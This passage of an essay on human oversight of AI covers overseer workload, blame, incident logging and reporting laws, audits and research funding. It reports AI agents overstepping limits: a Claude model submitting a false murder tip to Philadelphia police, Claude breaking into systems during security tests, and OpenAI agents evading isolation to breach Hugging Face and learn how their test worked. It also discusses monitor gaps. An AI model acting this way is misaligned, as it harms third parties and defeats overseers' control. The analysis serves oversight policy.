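An employer can make disagreement safer by letting a rejection take effect at once and requiring any manager who reverses it to record why. It can ask for reasons in a random sample of all cases, as suggested above for the Polish clerks. It can also appraise overseers by how often independent experts agree with a sample of their decisions, instead of by their speed or agreement with the software. Overseers also need someone outside their management chain to whom they can report pressure. The California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575* (2026) describes a bill that would require clinics to tell staff that they may override an AI tool. Such a notice is useful, but staff will also watch how their clinic treats the first colleague who relies on it.

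People become less alert during long stretches of checking. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. The testers whom Anthropic hired to approve commands also became less careful during a session. Reviewing claims is more varied than watching a clock, so an employer should check how many planted errors its own reviewers catch at different times of day before deciding how often to rotate them. Handling appeals is a good alternative to checking, and it shows overseers how their mistakes affect people. Another is deciding some cases without the software, which also helps them keep their skills.

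Some cases should go straight to an expert, such as those with missing records, a rare condition or a subject outside the reviewer's training. Referring a case must not count against the reviewer's daily total, or reviewers will stop referring them. The employer should also track how long referred cases wait, because a patient whose claim waits a month for a specialist gains little from the extra care.

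The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, took a similar view in its September 2025 guidance on human oversight of automated decisions. It warned against assuming that a person's presence is enough to prevent harm. It said the organisations that build and use a system must give overseers the means to intervene, the information to judge an output and the freedom to overrule it. An overseer or a union could use the guidance to argue that an employer's arrangements fall short, although it creates no new legal duty.

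### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it often takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

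One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the control-room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Investigators criticised the operators for misreading the situation, although the control room had misled them. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised.

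A person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure may still have done something wrong. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and stopped putting a second person in the car, and that its software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Vasquez had some control and some responsibility, but she alone faced criminal charges for a failure that others had helped to cause. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

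Cigna's medical directors had more power than a test driver. A licensed doctor who signs 60,000 denials in a month must know they aren't reviewing each one. But executives designed PxDx, and patients saw the doctors' names on the letters instead of theirs. SB 1120 could add to this problem by requiring insurers to give the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible when they write to a doctor or hospital to refuse a request. This helps a treating doctor who wants to argue the case, but it also directs that doctor's anger at someone who may have had no say in the caseload.

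Employers can design oversight jobs so that responsibility better matches control. They can write down what each overseer is able to change and hold the overseer responsible only for that. They can record the overseer's caseload with each decision, so that anyone who investigates a mistake sees both. They can also let overseers refuse new cases once they reach the tested caseload limit, and hold any manager who overrules a refusal responsible for the result.

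Liability rules can help protect overseers and limit their workload. In many countries, employers must already compensate people injured by an employee's carelessness at work, but the employee can still face criminal charges and professional discipline. A legislature could presume that the employer is at fault whenever an overseer's workload was higher than the level at which the employer had tested them. SB 1120 already lets California's regulator fine the insurer for each failure. Overseers who can't be punished may take less care, but keeping them liable for deliberate or reckless conduct would deal with the worst cases, including a driver who watches her phone instead of the road.

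### Warning signs in an organisation's own data

Most organisations that use AI already record enough to notice when oversight has become a formality. The easiest sign to find is a very low override rate. If experts recheck a random sample and find that the software is wrong in 5% of cases, but overseers override it in 0.5%, the overseers are catching at most one error in ten, even if every override was correct. If the software is wrong in 0.5% of cases, the same override rate could mean that they catch every error. The rate can also be low because staff adjust the inputs beforehand, as some of the Polish clerks did.

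Very short review times are stronger evidence, because nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. But an average can mislead. If doctors had signed 290,000 claims in batches at 0.2 seconds each and spent 30 seconds on each of the other 10,000, the average would still have been about 1.2 seconds. An organisation should therefore look at the spread of times, and check whether staff read files in another program that the clock doesn't record. Even a proven lack of review doesn't show that the decisions were wrong, because a matching rule can be right without anyone checking it.

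If managers reverse nearly every decision by overseers to override the AI, the overseers probably have no real authority. But the overseers could instead be rejecting sound outputs, in which case the managers are right to step in. Independent experts can check by deciding a sample of the disputed cases again without knowing who took which side.

The success rate of appeals needs the same caution, because it covers only the denials that patients appealed. After ProPublica's report, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the congressional committee looking into PxDx, wrote to Cigna about a different kind of decision, its refusals to approve treatment in advance. According to ProPublica, she said that about 80% of these refusals are overturned, and she was concerned that PxDx might be making patients pay for care that their insurance should cover. Suppose that patients appealed 5% of the 300,000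 PxDx denials, as Cigna expected, and won 80% of the time. Then 12,000 denials would be wrong, 3,000 would be right, and nobody would have checked the other 285,000, so anywhere from 4% to 99% of all the denials could be wrong.

Only a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody overrode or appealed, can narrow that range. The experts who recheck the sample should not see what the software or the overseer decided. Staff should be able to say in confidence what happens when they disagree with the software, because overrides they were afraid to make don't appear in the data.

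## Recording failures and investigating them independently

In the 1970s, aviation had the same trouble with frightened staff. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, because the crew had misunderstood how low they could fly on approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's pilots.

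### How aviation learns from failures

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects near misses like United's. The FAA had first tried to collect them itself, but pilots didn't trust an agency that could take away their licences. So the FAA pays NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the system.

A pilot, controller or mechanic writes down what went wrong. NASA's analysts read the report, phone the reporter if something is unclear, remove identifying details and send back the part of the form with the name on it. They warn the FAA about urgent hazards and publish anonymous reports in a database. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has had a clean record for five years, which gives pilots a personal reason to report. The protection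 doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

Flight recorders provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. They run automatically, survive most crashes and store a fixed list of measurements, but they must keep the data long enough. On the 737 MAX that lost a panel in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of audio and recorded over the crew's conversation before anyone switched it off. Congress has since required 25 hours on new airliners.

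The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and has been separate from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, since 1975. It can't write rules or fine anyone, so it can criticise the regulator without criticising itself. The FAA must answer its recommendations within 90 days. Manufacturers' engineers help it establish the facts but don't take part in the analysis. People suing for damages can't use its conclusions about the cause, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. The NTSB found fault with Uber as well as its safety driver.

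### What a log must contain

Shneiderman wanted the equivalent of a flight recorder in every robot. An airliner's recorder stores physical measurements such as speed and altitude, but an AI system's log has to show what information the system had and what people did with its output. Suppose a customer complains in March that the refund agent in the earlier example wrongly refused a claim in December. An outside investigator would need at least the following:

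| What the investigator needs to establish | What the log must hold |
|---|---|
| What the agent was supposed to do | Its instructions, the shop's rule and its permissions on that day |
| What it had to go on | The customer's message and photo, and any records it looked up, as they then stood |
| Which software produced the answer | The exact model version and settings |
| What it did | Every action in order, with the time and the reply from the other system |
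| What staff did | What the screen showed them, who approved or changed the proposal, and how long they took |
| What happened next | The payment or refusal, any appeal and any correction |

The log has to store the answer itself, because running the model again may give a different one and the provider may have retired that version of the model by March. Neither the agent nor the staff involved should be able to edit the log. Even a complete log may not explain why a model gave its answer, since the reasons the model writes out aren't always what produced the answer. But if the model is still available, the investigator can change one detail of the recorded claim at a time and see whether the result changes.

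Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. It sets a minimum list of what to record only for remote biometric identification systems, which must log the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. For other high-risk systems, it leaves the details to standards. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content, while a European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. By June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was open for comments. Only the European standard can give companies a presumption of complying with the Act.

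The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for a yearly review of the admissions tool, or for the Cigna patient who waited seven months for an outside decision. Keeping logs for longer means holding more personal data, so organisations should limit who can open the logs and record each time somebody does.

### What companies must report

Three US states and the EU have passed laws that create parts of aviation's system for AI.

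| Law | Whom it covers | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models built or operated in New York, except universities | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
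| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audit | 2028, for the audits |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and major disruption of infrastructure | In practice, when the other high-risk duties begin, in December 2027 or August 2028 |

New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King. None of the reporting deadlines in the table starts until a company has noticed the failure.

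The two states' laws cover very little of what usually goes wrong with AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the incidents that California's law covers: serious harm after someone tampers with a model, a catastrophe, injury after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Only the last can be a near miss. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A coding agent that wipes a small firm's files and a hiring tool that rejects a thousand good candidates both fall far below that threshold.

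Article 73 covers more of everyday life because its "serious incidents" include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring tool that discriminated against women could therefore count. But the provider can report the discrimination only after learning of it, usually from an employer that may not have noticed it either. The Act exempts systems already on the market from this duty along with the others. A separate article requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

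The required reports also contain little detail. Under the section of SB 53 that CounselStack reproduces, a report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York's law requires the same four items. Neither law requires the log, the cause or the remedy, or creates an investigator like the NTSB to obtain them.

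Members of the public can report incidents in both states. California also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage these risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists whistleblower protection as a difference between the two laws. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act.

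Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who accuse their employer, but aviation's reporting system also protects people who admit their own mistakes. An overseer who approved a dangerous command would need that protection. A regulator could copy the system for AI by having reports sent to a body with no power to punish, and by treating a prompt, honest report as a reason to waive the penalty for an unintentional mistake.

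### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a site where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and submitted a form there, claiming to remember "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect.

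The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms. After reading the transcript, Anthropic said Claude seemed to be producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, but the police would have had a false lead either way.

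Anthropic had a record of the tip in its transcript and the police had the tip itself, but at first neither knew about it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic contacted them. The spam marking kept it from investigators, but the police haven't explained what triggered the marking, so nobody can count on it to block another false tip.

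Monitoring failed because it covered too little of the testing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published while the tip was still undiscovered, Anthropic acknowledged that it had watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran but had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A company that checks one transcript in 100 has a 1% chance of seeing any particular false tip. The article also describes cases in which automated monitors flagged flawed training environments and human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

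Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company also searched its records that summer for a different kind of failure. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found the missing set in August while assembling files for an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, so arranging the review helped uncover the fourth case before METR had read anything.

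The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. At a minute each, one person would have needed about 85 years of full-time work to read them, so using AI was unavoidable, though Claude may share blind spots with the models it was checking. On 9 September Anthropic reported no further cases as severe as the break-ins. It discovered the false tip 19 days later. The tip was a polite paragraph in a web form and left no trace of an intrusion, so a search for break-ins could easily miss it.

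Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by six days, and a 15-day limit would not have shortened it at all. Neither state would have classed the tip as a critical safety incident, because it hurt nobody. Faster detection would have helped much more, so a law aimed at cases like this should also set a maximum time for checking what agents have done on other people's systems.

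Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other cases in which Claude sent forms it shouldn't have or worked around restrictions. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are fair reasons, but without the names outsiders can't check most of the account. Philadelphia's police chose to publish their own statement first.

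After the discovery, Anthropic ended the test and added a further check to future ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. New measures to detect and block the behaviour now cover most evaluations and internal use of agents. Search Engine Journal reports that these measures stopped every known case when Anthropic tested them. This test was necessary but easy to pass, because the engineers knew what to look for. Anthropic announced no change to web access in the products it sells.

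### Why companies keep quiet

A company that reports a failure gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. After an OpenAI agent allegedly entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, a non-profit group sued OpenAI, which called the case meritless. Because of such cases, lawyers will advise their clients to record as little as possible.

Legislators could protect the analysis that a company writes to help investigators learn from a failure, as the law protects the NTSB's conclusions. Claimants couldn't use that analysis, but they could still obtain the log and other facts, since without these an injured person may have no case. Near misses could have stronger protection because nobody has been hurt or needs compensation.

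Trade secrecy is the other usual reason for not disclosing failures. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the authorities may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. This protects companies' secrets, but other developers also need to learn what went wrong. NASA's practice of publishing accounts of incidents without names suits most AI failures. It works less well when only three or four companies could have built the system, and the body that receives the report may then have to publish a general warning instead.

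Under-reporting is hard to measure because nobody counts the incidents that go unreported. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who told Reuters he suspected that leading AI companies had had other incidents they hadn't detected or disclosed. An organisation can estimate under-reporting among its own staff by comparing their reports with the logs. If the logs show that overseers stopped 200 harmful actions last year, and they filed ten near-miss reports, about 5% of the near misses they caught were reported. Managers should treat a rise in reports as good news until they have checked whether failures have risen too, because a department that loses its bonus for reporting 40 near misses is likely to report far fewer the next year.

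### A new safety board or stronger agencies

Shneiderman would rather strengthen existing agencies than create a national algorithm safety board, which makes sense when investigating a failure requires specialist knowledge. Finding out why a hospital's software missed a bleed, for example, takes both doctors and computer scientists. The agency that regulates medical devices already employs both and has legal powers over the manufacturer.

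Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise's first reports to the regulator left out the dragging. The regulator had the power to demand a full account, and Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A new board would have needed years to get such powers.

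But existing agencies have two weaknesses that more money won't fix. An agency that approved a system has a reason to be lenient when it fails, as the FAA's part in the 737 MAX disasters shows. And a general-purpose AI agent may cause harm in a field that has no suitable regulator. No federal agency is responsible for false tips to the police, so in the Philadelphia case the company investigated itself.

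A small independent board could take these two kinds of case and leave the rest to the existing agencies. It would need the power to demand logs and preserve a copy of the model, and a laboratory that the other agencies could also use. The NTSB covers ships, trains and pipelines as well as aircraft with roughly 400 staff, so one board can handle several industries. An AI board could not investigate every failure and would have to choose the cases that others could learn most from, including some near misses. The biggest difference from aviation is that AI failures can go unnoticed by outsiders, so a board that waited for companies to report them would mostly hear about failures already in the news.

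### Auditors whom the audited company pays

Illinois's law is appealing because audits can happen before a failure. But audits have a well-known flaw. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may lose the client by finding too many problems.

The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Normally each plant hired its own pollution auditor. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant met the pollution limit when it didn't, and the plants they audited later polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

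A state could do the same for AI by collecting a fee from each developer and assigning auditors from an approved list. However, a frontier model is harder to check than a smokestack, and many of the people who can check one have worked for the developers or hope to. The state would have to pay enough to attract these people, and it would have to stop them from consulting for any developer they audit.

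It would also have to decide what auditors check. An auditor who read 10,000 transcripts chosen at random from 481 million would have about one chance in 48,000 of seeing any particular one, so would almost certainly miss a single false tip. The auditor could instead run a seeded-error test of the developer's monitoring, planting 50 transcripts in which an agent sends a form, deletes a file or contacts a stranger without permission. The audit report would state how many the developer found and how many days it took.

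## Changing what AI research funds and rewards

An auditor can measure how well people and software catch failures together by planting errors in a developer's monitoring. Most AI research does not measure this joint performance. Researchers usually run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, on a model working alone, so the rankings do not reflect how much a model helps people do better work.

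### How the model with the higher score can give the worse result

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) criticises researchers for treating a task as solved once a machine working alone beats people at it. Most benchmarks reward confident, definite answers, so developers have little reason to build a model that expresses uncertainty or asks a useful question. The paper cites a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which found that a more accurate model can make a human-AI team less successful, because people struggle to predict when a more complex model will fail.

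In an invented example, a pharmacy tests two models that assess whether prescriptions are safe. Model A presents every answer with the same confidence, so the pharmacists glance at all of them. Model B marks 200 of its 1,000 answers as doubtful, including 110 of its 140 errors, and the pharmacists look only at those 200.

| Out of 1,000 prescriptions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the model works alone | 900 | 860 |
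| Prescriptions the pharmacists look at | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors they correct | 20 | 80 |
| Correct answers they spoil | 30 | 10 |
| Correct when they work together | 890 | 930 |

A benchmark would rank model A first, but the pharmacy does better with model B and needs only a fifth as many human checks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab wants tests of joint work by people and AI to count minutes of human time as well as computing, which would show that reduction.

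In real tests with people, the effects are smaller than in this example. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), 650 online workers answered maths, physics and moral questions from a well-known benchmark with the help of one of two models. Working alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher on average than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The gap shrank to nine points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to five when they tried the question themselves first. People often left out details that the benchmark supplies, but they also caught some of the weaker model's mistakes.

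GPT-4o still came out ahead, so in this experiment the benchmark exaggerated the difference between the two models but ranked them in the right order. Both models are now old, and few jobs involve answering multiple-choice physics questions.

Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) did find reversals in *CentaurBench*, which compared how well models performed seven work tasks with how well they advised a weaker worker on the same tasks. The model that was best at doing the work lost as an adviser on five of the seven. On three tasks, the worker did better with no advice. But the worker was itself an AI model, and other models judged the results, so somebody needs to repeat the test with people.

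### Scoring people and AI together

*AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) calls for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a first one might work. It would compare four ways of fixing real faults from public software projects: a programmer alone, the AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. Researchers would count the faults fixed, measure the time taken, and check whether people were right when they accepted or overruled the AI. They would also test the programmers without AI before and after the experiment.

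Nobody could do this for every version of every model, so Kulveit and colleagues propose cheap solo tests for all models, simulated users for the next stage, and real participants for systems close to release. They would also keep solo tests because some systems, such as self-driving cars, have to be safe when nobody is helping them.

The test without AI matters because a tool can improve someone's work while weakening their skill. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define a tool's usefulness as a change in what a person can do:

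U = C(after) − C(before)

C is a set of measurements, such as speed, accuracy and retention, for a particular person, goal and workplace. The result depends on what counts as "before". Suppose a junior programmer solves 50 of 100 test tasks before she has an AI assistant. A year later she solves 75 with it and 45 without it. The assistant now adds 30 tasks (75 − 45), but her own ability has fallen by five (45 − 50). If similar programmers without the assistant improved from 50 to 60 that year, her unaided score is 15 lower than it would have been without the assistant (45 − 60).

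Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 examples of good test results that did not lead to useful products. In one, a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. They chose examples that illustrate the problem, so the collection can't show how often it happens.

Long conversations need their own tests because, as *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) points out, scoring single replies misses patterns such as repeatedly encouraging a user to depend on the model. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) identifies a related gap in safety tests and proposes judging agents by how reliable the person and the AI are together. Their joint reliability depends on whether both miss the same hazards, as it does for the two people who must confirm a face match.

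### Proposals for public money

Grants, like benchmarks, influence what researchers work on. Shneiderman asked the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to favour human-centred projects, with its AI institutes in mind. The institutes' 2021 call for proposals already listed human–AI interaction first among eight themes and encouraged "participatory and inclusive design", but he thought good intentions would not be enough.

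Reviewers need a way to tell which projects are human-centred, because any applicant can add a paragraph about users. The NSF could require each proposal to name the people who will use the system, include a partner who can provide access to them, and state what result would count as failure. It could also hold back part of the grant until the team has tested a prototype with those people.

The Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories in North America, went further. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025), written for the association, recommended that funders consult community partners while drafting a call for proposals, and that reviewers judge whether communities lead a project as well as whether they take part. It also recommended that funders simplify the paperwork for partners who don't know the system, and that governments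 require regular audits of AI's social effects.

Child welfare, one of the paper's examples, shows the difference between leading and taking part most clearly. A university might ask foster families to comment on software that predicts risk to children. If an organisation of foster families led the project, it could decide to spend the money on something other than prediction. The paper acknowledges that solutions made for one community may not spread to others. The question in its title also applies to community partners, since the organisation best at applying for grants may not speak for most families.

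The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want policy to favour AI that makes workers' skills more valuable. In their paper *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (The Hamilton Project, Brookings Institution, 2026), they imagine software for aircraft mechanics. One version gives orders that a less skilled person could follow, which would lower mechanics' pay. Another helps mechanics diagnose harder faults. They argue that companies build too little of the second kind, partly because managers may want to depend less on workers who can bargain for a share of the profits.

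The nine proposed policies include grants for research on how AI can improve people's decisions and learning, and prize competitions that let rival teams try different approaches. The tax system would also stop favouring software over staff. If taxes add 25% to the cost of labour and 5% to the cost of software, a worker paid $100 for a job costs the employer $125, while software that does the same job for $115 before tax costs $120.75. The employer buys the software, although it uses $15 more in resources. If both taxes were 15%, the worker would cost $115 and the software $132.25, and the employer would keep the worker.

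Equal taxes would remove one reason for replacing people, but would not make any product easier to control. The economists compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, and guess that the two are technically similar. A funder who wants to keep workers in control therefore has to look at how employers will use a tool, and perhaps attach conditions to that use.

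Governments may have more influence over AI research through what they buy than through grants. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, but its insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the country's health costs in 2023. After a 2009 law introduced payments for hospitals that adopted electronic records and penalties for those that didn't, the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. Medicare could similarly make payment for an AI tool depend on a trial of doctors using it.

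### What funders have done

The NSF began its AI institutes in 2020 and typically gives each one up to $20 million over about five years. In July 2025 it announced $100 million for five institutes and a body to coordinate the network. One of them, led by Brown University, studies how people interact with AI assistants, starting with mental health. The NSF judges proposals on scientific merit and wider benefits to society, and the institutes must combine basic research with work on a practical problem. Human-centred projects can meet these criteria, but they don't get the preference Shneiderman wanted.

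Funding is also less secure than it was. The White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget from about $9 billion in 2025 to $3.9 billion in 2026. Congress refused and approved $8.75 billion in January 2026, but a university planning a five-year study with a hospital has to consider what may happen in the next four budgets.

The UK's main research funder set up Responsible AI UK in 2023 with £31 million. One of its larger grants gave £3.5 million to a Glasgow-led project that develops ways for people without technical training to check AI systems for harm, in fields such as health and cultural heritage. The project comes closer to what the Computing Research Association recommends, because users and people affected by a system help to judge it.

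Publications and partnerships are easy to count in both programmes, but these counts don't show whether the grants gave anyone more control over an AI system.

### Three studies that are missing

Gaube and colleagues end their framework for human oversight with a list of unsolved problems, three of which would make good priorities for a funder. The costs below are rough estimates that assume $120,000 a year for each researcher and $60 an hour for each participating professional.

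| What nobody knows well enough | Study | Time and cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which working conditions help overseers catch errors in real jobs | Trial in 40 workplace teams | 2 years, $750,000 | Employers' logs, and permission to plant errors |
| Whether people who rely on AI lose the skill to oversee it | Follow 300 trainees | 3 years, $1 million | An employer willing to vary how trainees use AI |
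| How many agents one person can supervise | Simulated workplace with 200 professionals | 1 year, $450,000 | Fixed versions of the models, with full logs |

In the field trial, researchers would randomly give half the teams a lower caseload and plant 50 errors in each team's work. If mistakes within a team are only slightly alike (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of errors caught. A trial with four teams would probably not detect that rise.

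There is some evidence that skills decline. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and others at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4%. The study compared two periods, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. A stronger study would randomly assign some trainees to work without AI one day a week, and test all trainees without AI at the start and after six, 12 and 36 months. It should recruit extra trainees, because many will change jobs.

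Where people can't oversee a group of agents in real time, Gaube and colleagues suggest setting limits before the agents start. Researchers could test this in the simulated workplace by giving each participant one, five or 20 agents. Half the participants would watch their agents live, and half would set limits and review only the exceptions. They would all face some planted failures that arise only when two agents' harmless-looking actions combine.

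Agents also affect one another. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an OpenAI security test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face's systems to learn how the test worked.

Törnberg proposes running matched groups of AI agents on the same tasks under different rules, while people keep authority over the goals and the acceptable risks. For example, one group might have to review others' scientific papers before submitting their own, while another could choose whether to review. Researchers would plant errors in the papers to see which group found more, and separately check whether the agents kept to their permitted goals. Each paper would be traceable to a person or organisation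 responsible for the agent.

Such experiments could be quick and cheap because they need few human participants. For the same reason, they can't show whether people would notice a group of agents going wrong. They also can't settle whose goals the agents should serve, as Törnberg acknowledges. His main example is a journal for AI researchers that he designed and runs, so someone else should test the idea.

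### Access, speed and careers

Money is not the only obstacle, since the three studies would together cost about $2.2 million, less than a thousandth of what the US government spends on AI research in a year. Some useful tests cost far less. Chang and colleagues paid each participant $5 plus ten cents per correct answer, or roughly $4,000 for the main study before fees and salaries.

Companies hold most of the models, computing power and records of use, and they hire most of the specialists. The Hamilton Project paper reports that industry hired close to 70% of new US AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. University researchers can pay to use a model, but they can't see how millions of other people use it or stop the company from retiring it halfway through a trial. Since 2024 a US government pilot programme has given academics free computing power, but this solves only part of the problem.

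Funders could negotiate with companies on behalf of many universities, asking each company to keep one version of a model available until a trial ends. The company would also run researchers' analyses on its own records and return only the totals, as Amsterdam did for the journalists who examined its welfare model. Companies may still refuse, because the results could embarrass them. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a legal precedent by letting approved researchers demand data from very large online platforms.

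Slow studies also risk describing products that nobody uses any more. Platform trials, used in medicine, are a partial solution. They keep the same measurements and add new treatments as they appear, and an AI trial could add new models in the same way. Findings about caseloads or screen design may also stay useful for longer than findings about a particular model.

Testing with simulated users is faster still. Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on their data, which raised the correlation between its predictions and people's actual accuracy with a model by more than 20 points. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated users probably show too little tiredness and bias. Both are common reasons oversight fails, so a design could pass a simulated test even if tired people can't use it.

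University careers reward speed as well. A doctoral student could publish several benchmark papers in the time a three-year study takes to produce one, and that study might find no effect. Journals can help by accepting a study based on its design, before anyone knows the result. Conferences could require evidence from users when a paper claims that a system helps them. The Stanford lab points out that many machine-learning teams have little experience of experiments with people, so grants should also pay for psychologists and statisticians to help lead the work.

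### Whether funders should steer at all

The economist Joshua Gans objects that nobody can reliably identify "pro-worker" AI. The Hamilton Project paper says tools that let less skilled people do expert work have mixed effects, because they create competition for the experts. Gans replies that education also creates such competition, and nobody calls it bad for workers. He thinks economists should first identify what the market gets wrong and then choose a policy that corrects it. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, adds that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that no government can plan.

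A related objection is that improving the model helps users most. In the pharmacy example, a new version of model A that got 950 prescriptions right on its own would beat the pharmacists working with model B. A funder who had spent five years perfecting that teamwork would have gained little. Two findings give this objection some support. Chang and colleagues found that people did better with the stronger model, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person tends to make results worse where the AI is already better than the person.

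These are good reasons not to fund a favoured type of product, but much weaker reasons not to fund tests. A company that pays for a large trial of overseers' caseloads can't stop its competitors from using the results, so companies will pay for too few such trials. This is the kind of market failure Gans wants economists to identify. Companies already have strong reasons to make models more capable, so public money adds less to that work. The trial is also useful whatever it finds, because a hospital needs to know if its doctors no longer improve on the AI's decisions.

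Prizes would reduce the risk of choosing badly. A funder could set a target, such as halving the number of dangerous prescriptions a pharmacy misses, without taking up more staff time, and pay whichever team met it in an independent trial, even if the winning system was fully automatic. A funder that also wanted patients to be able to challenge decisions would have to include that in the target, because teams will neglect anything that doesn't count towards the prize.

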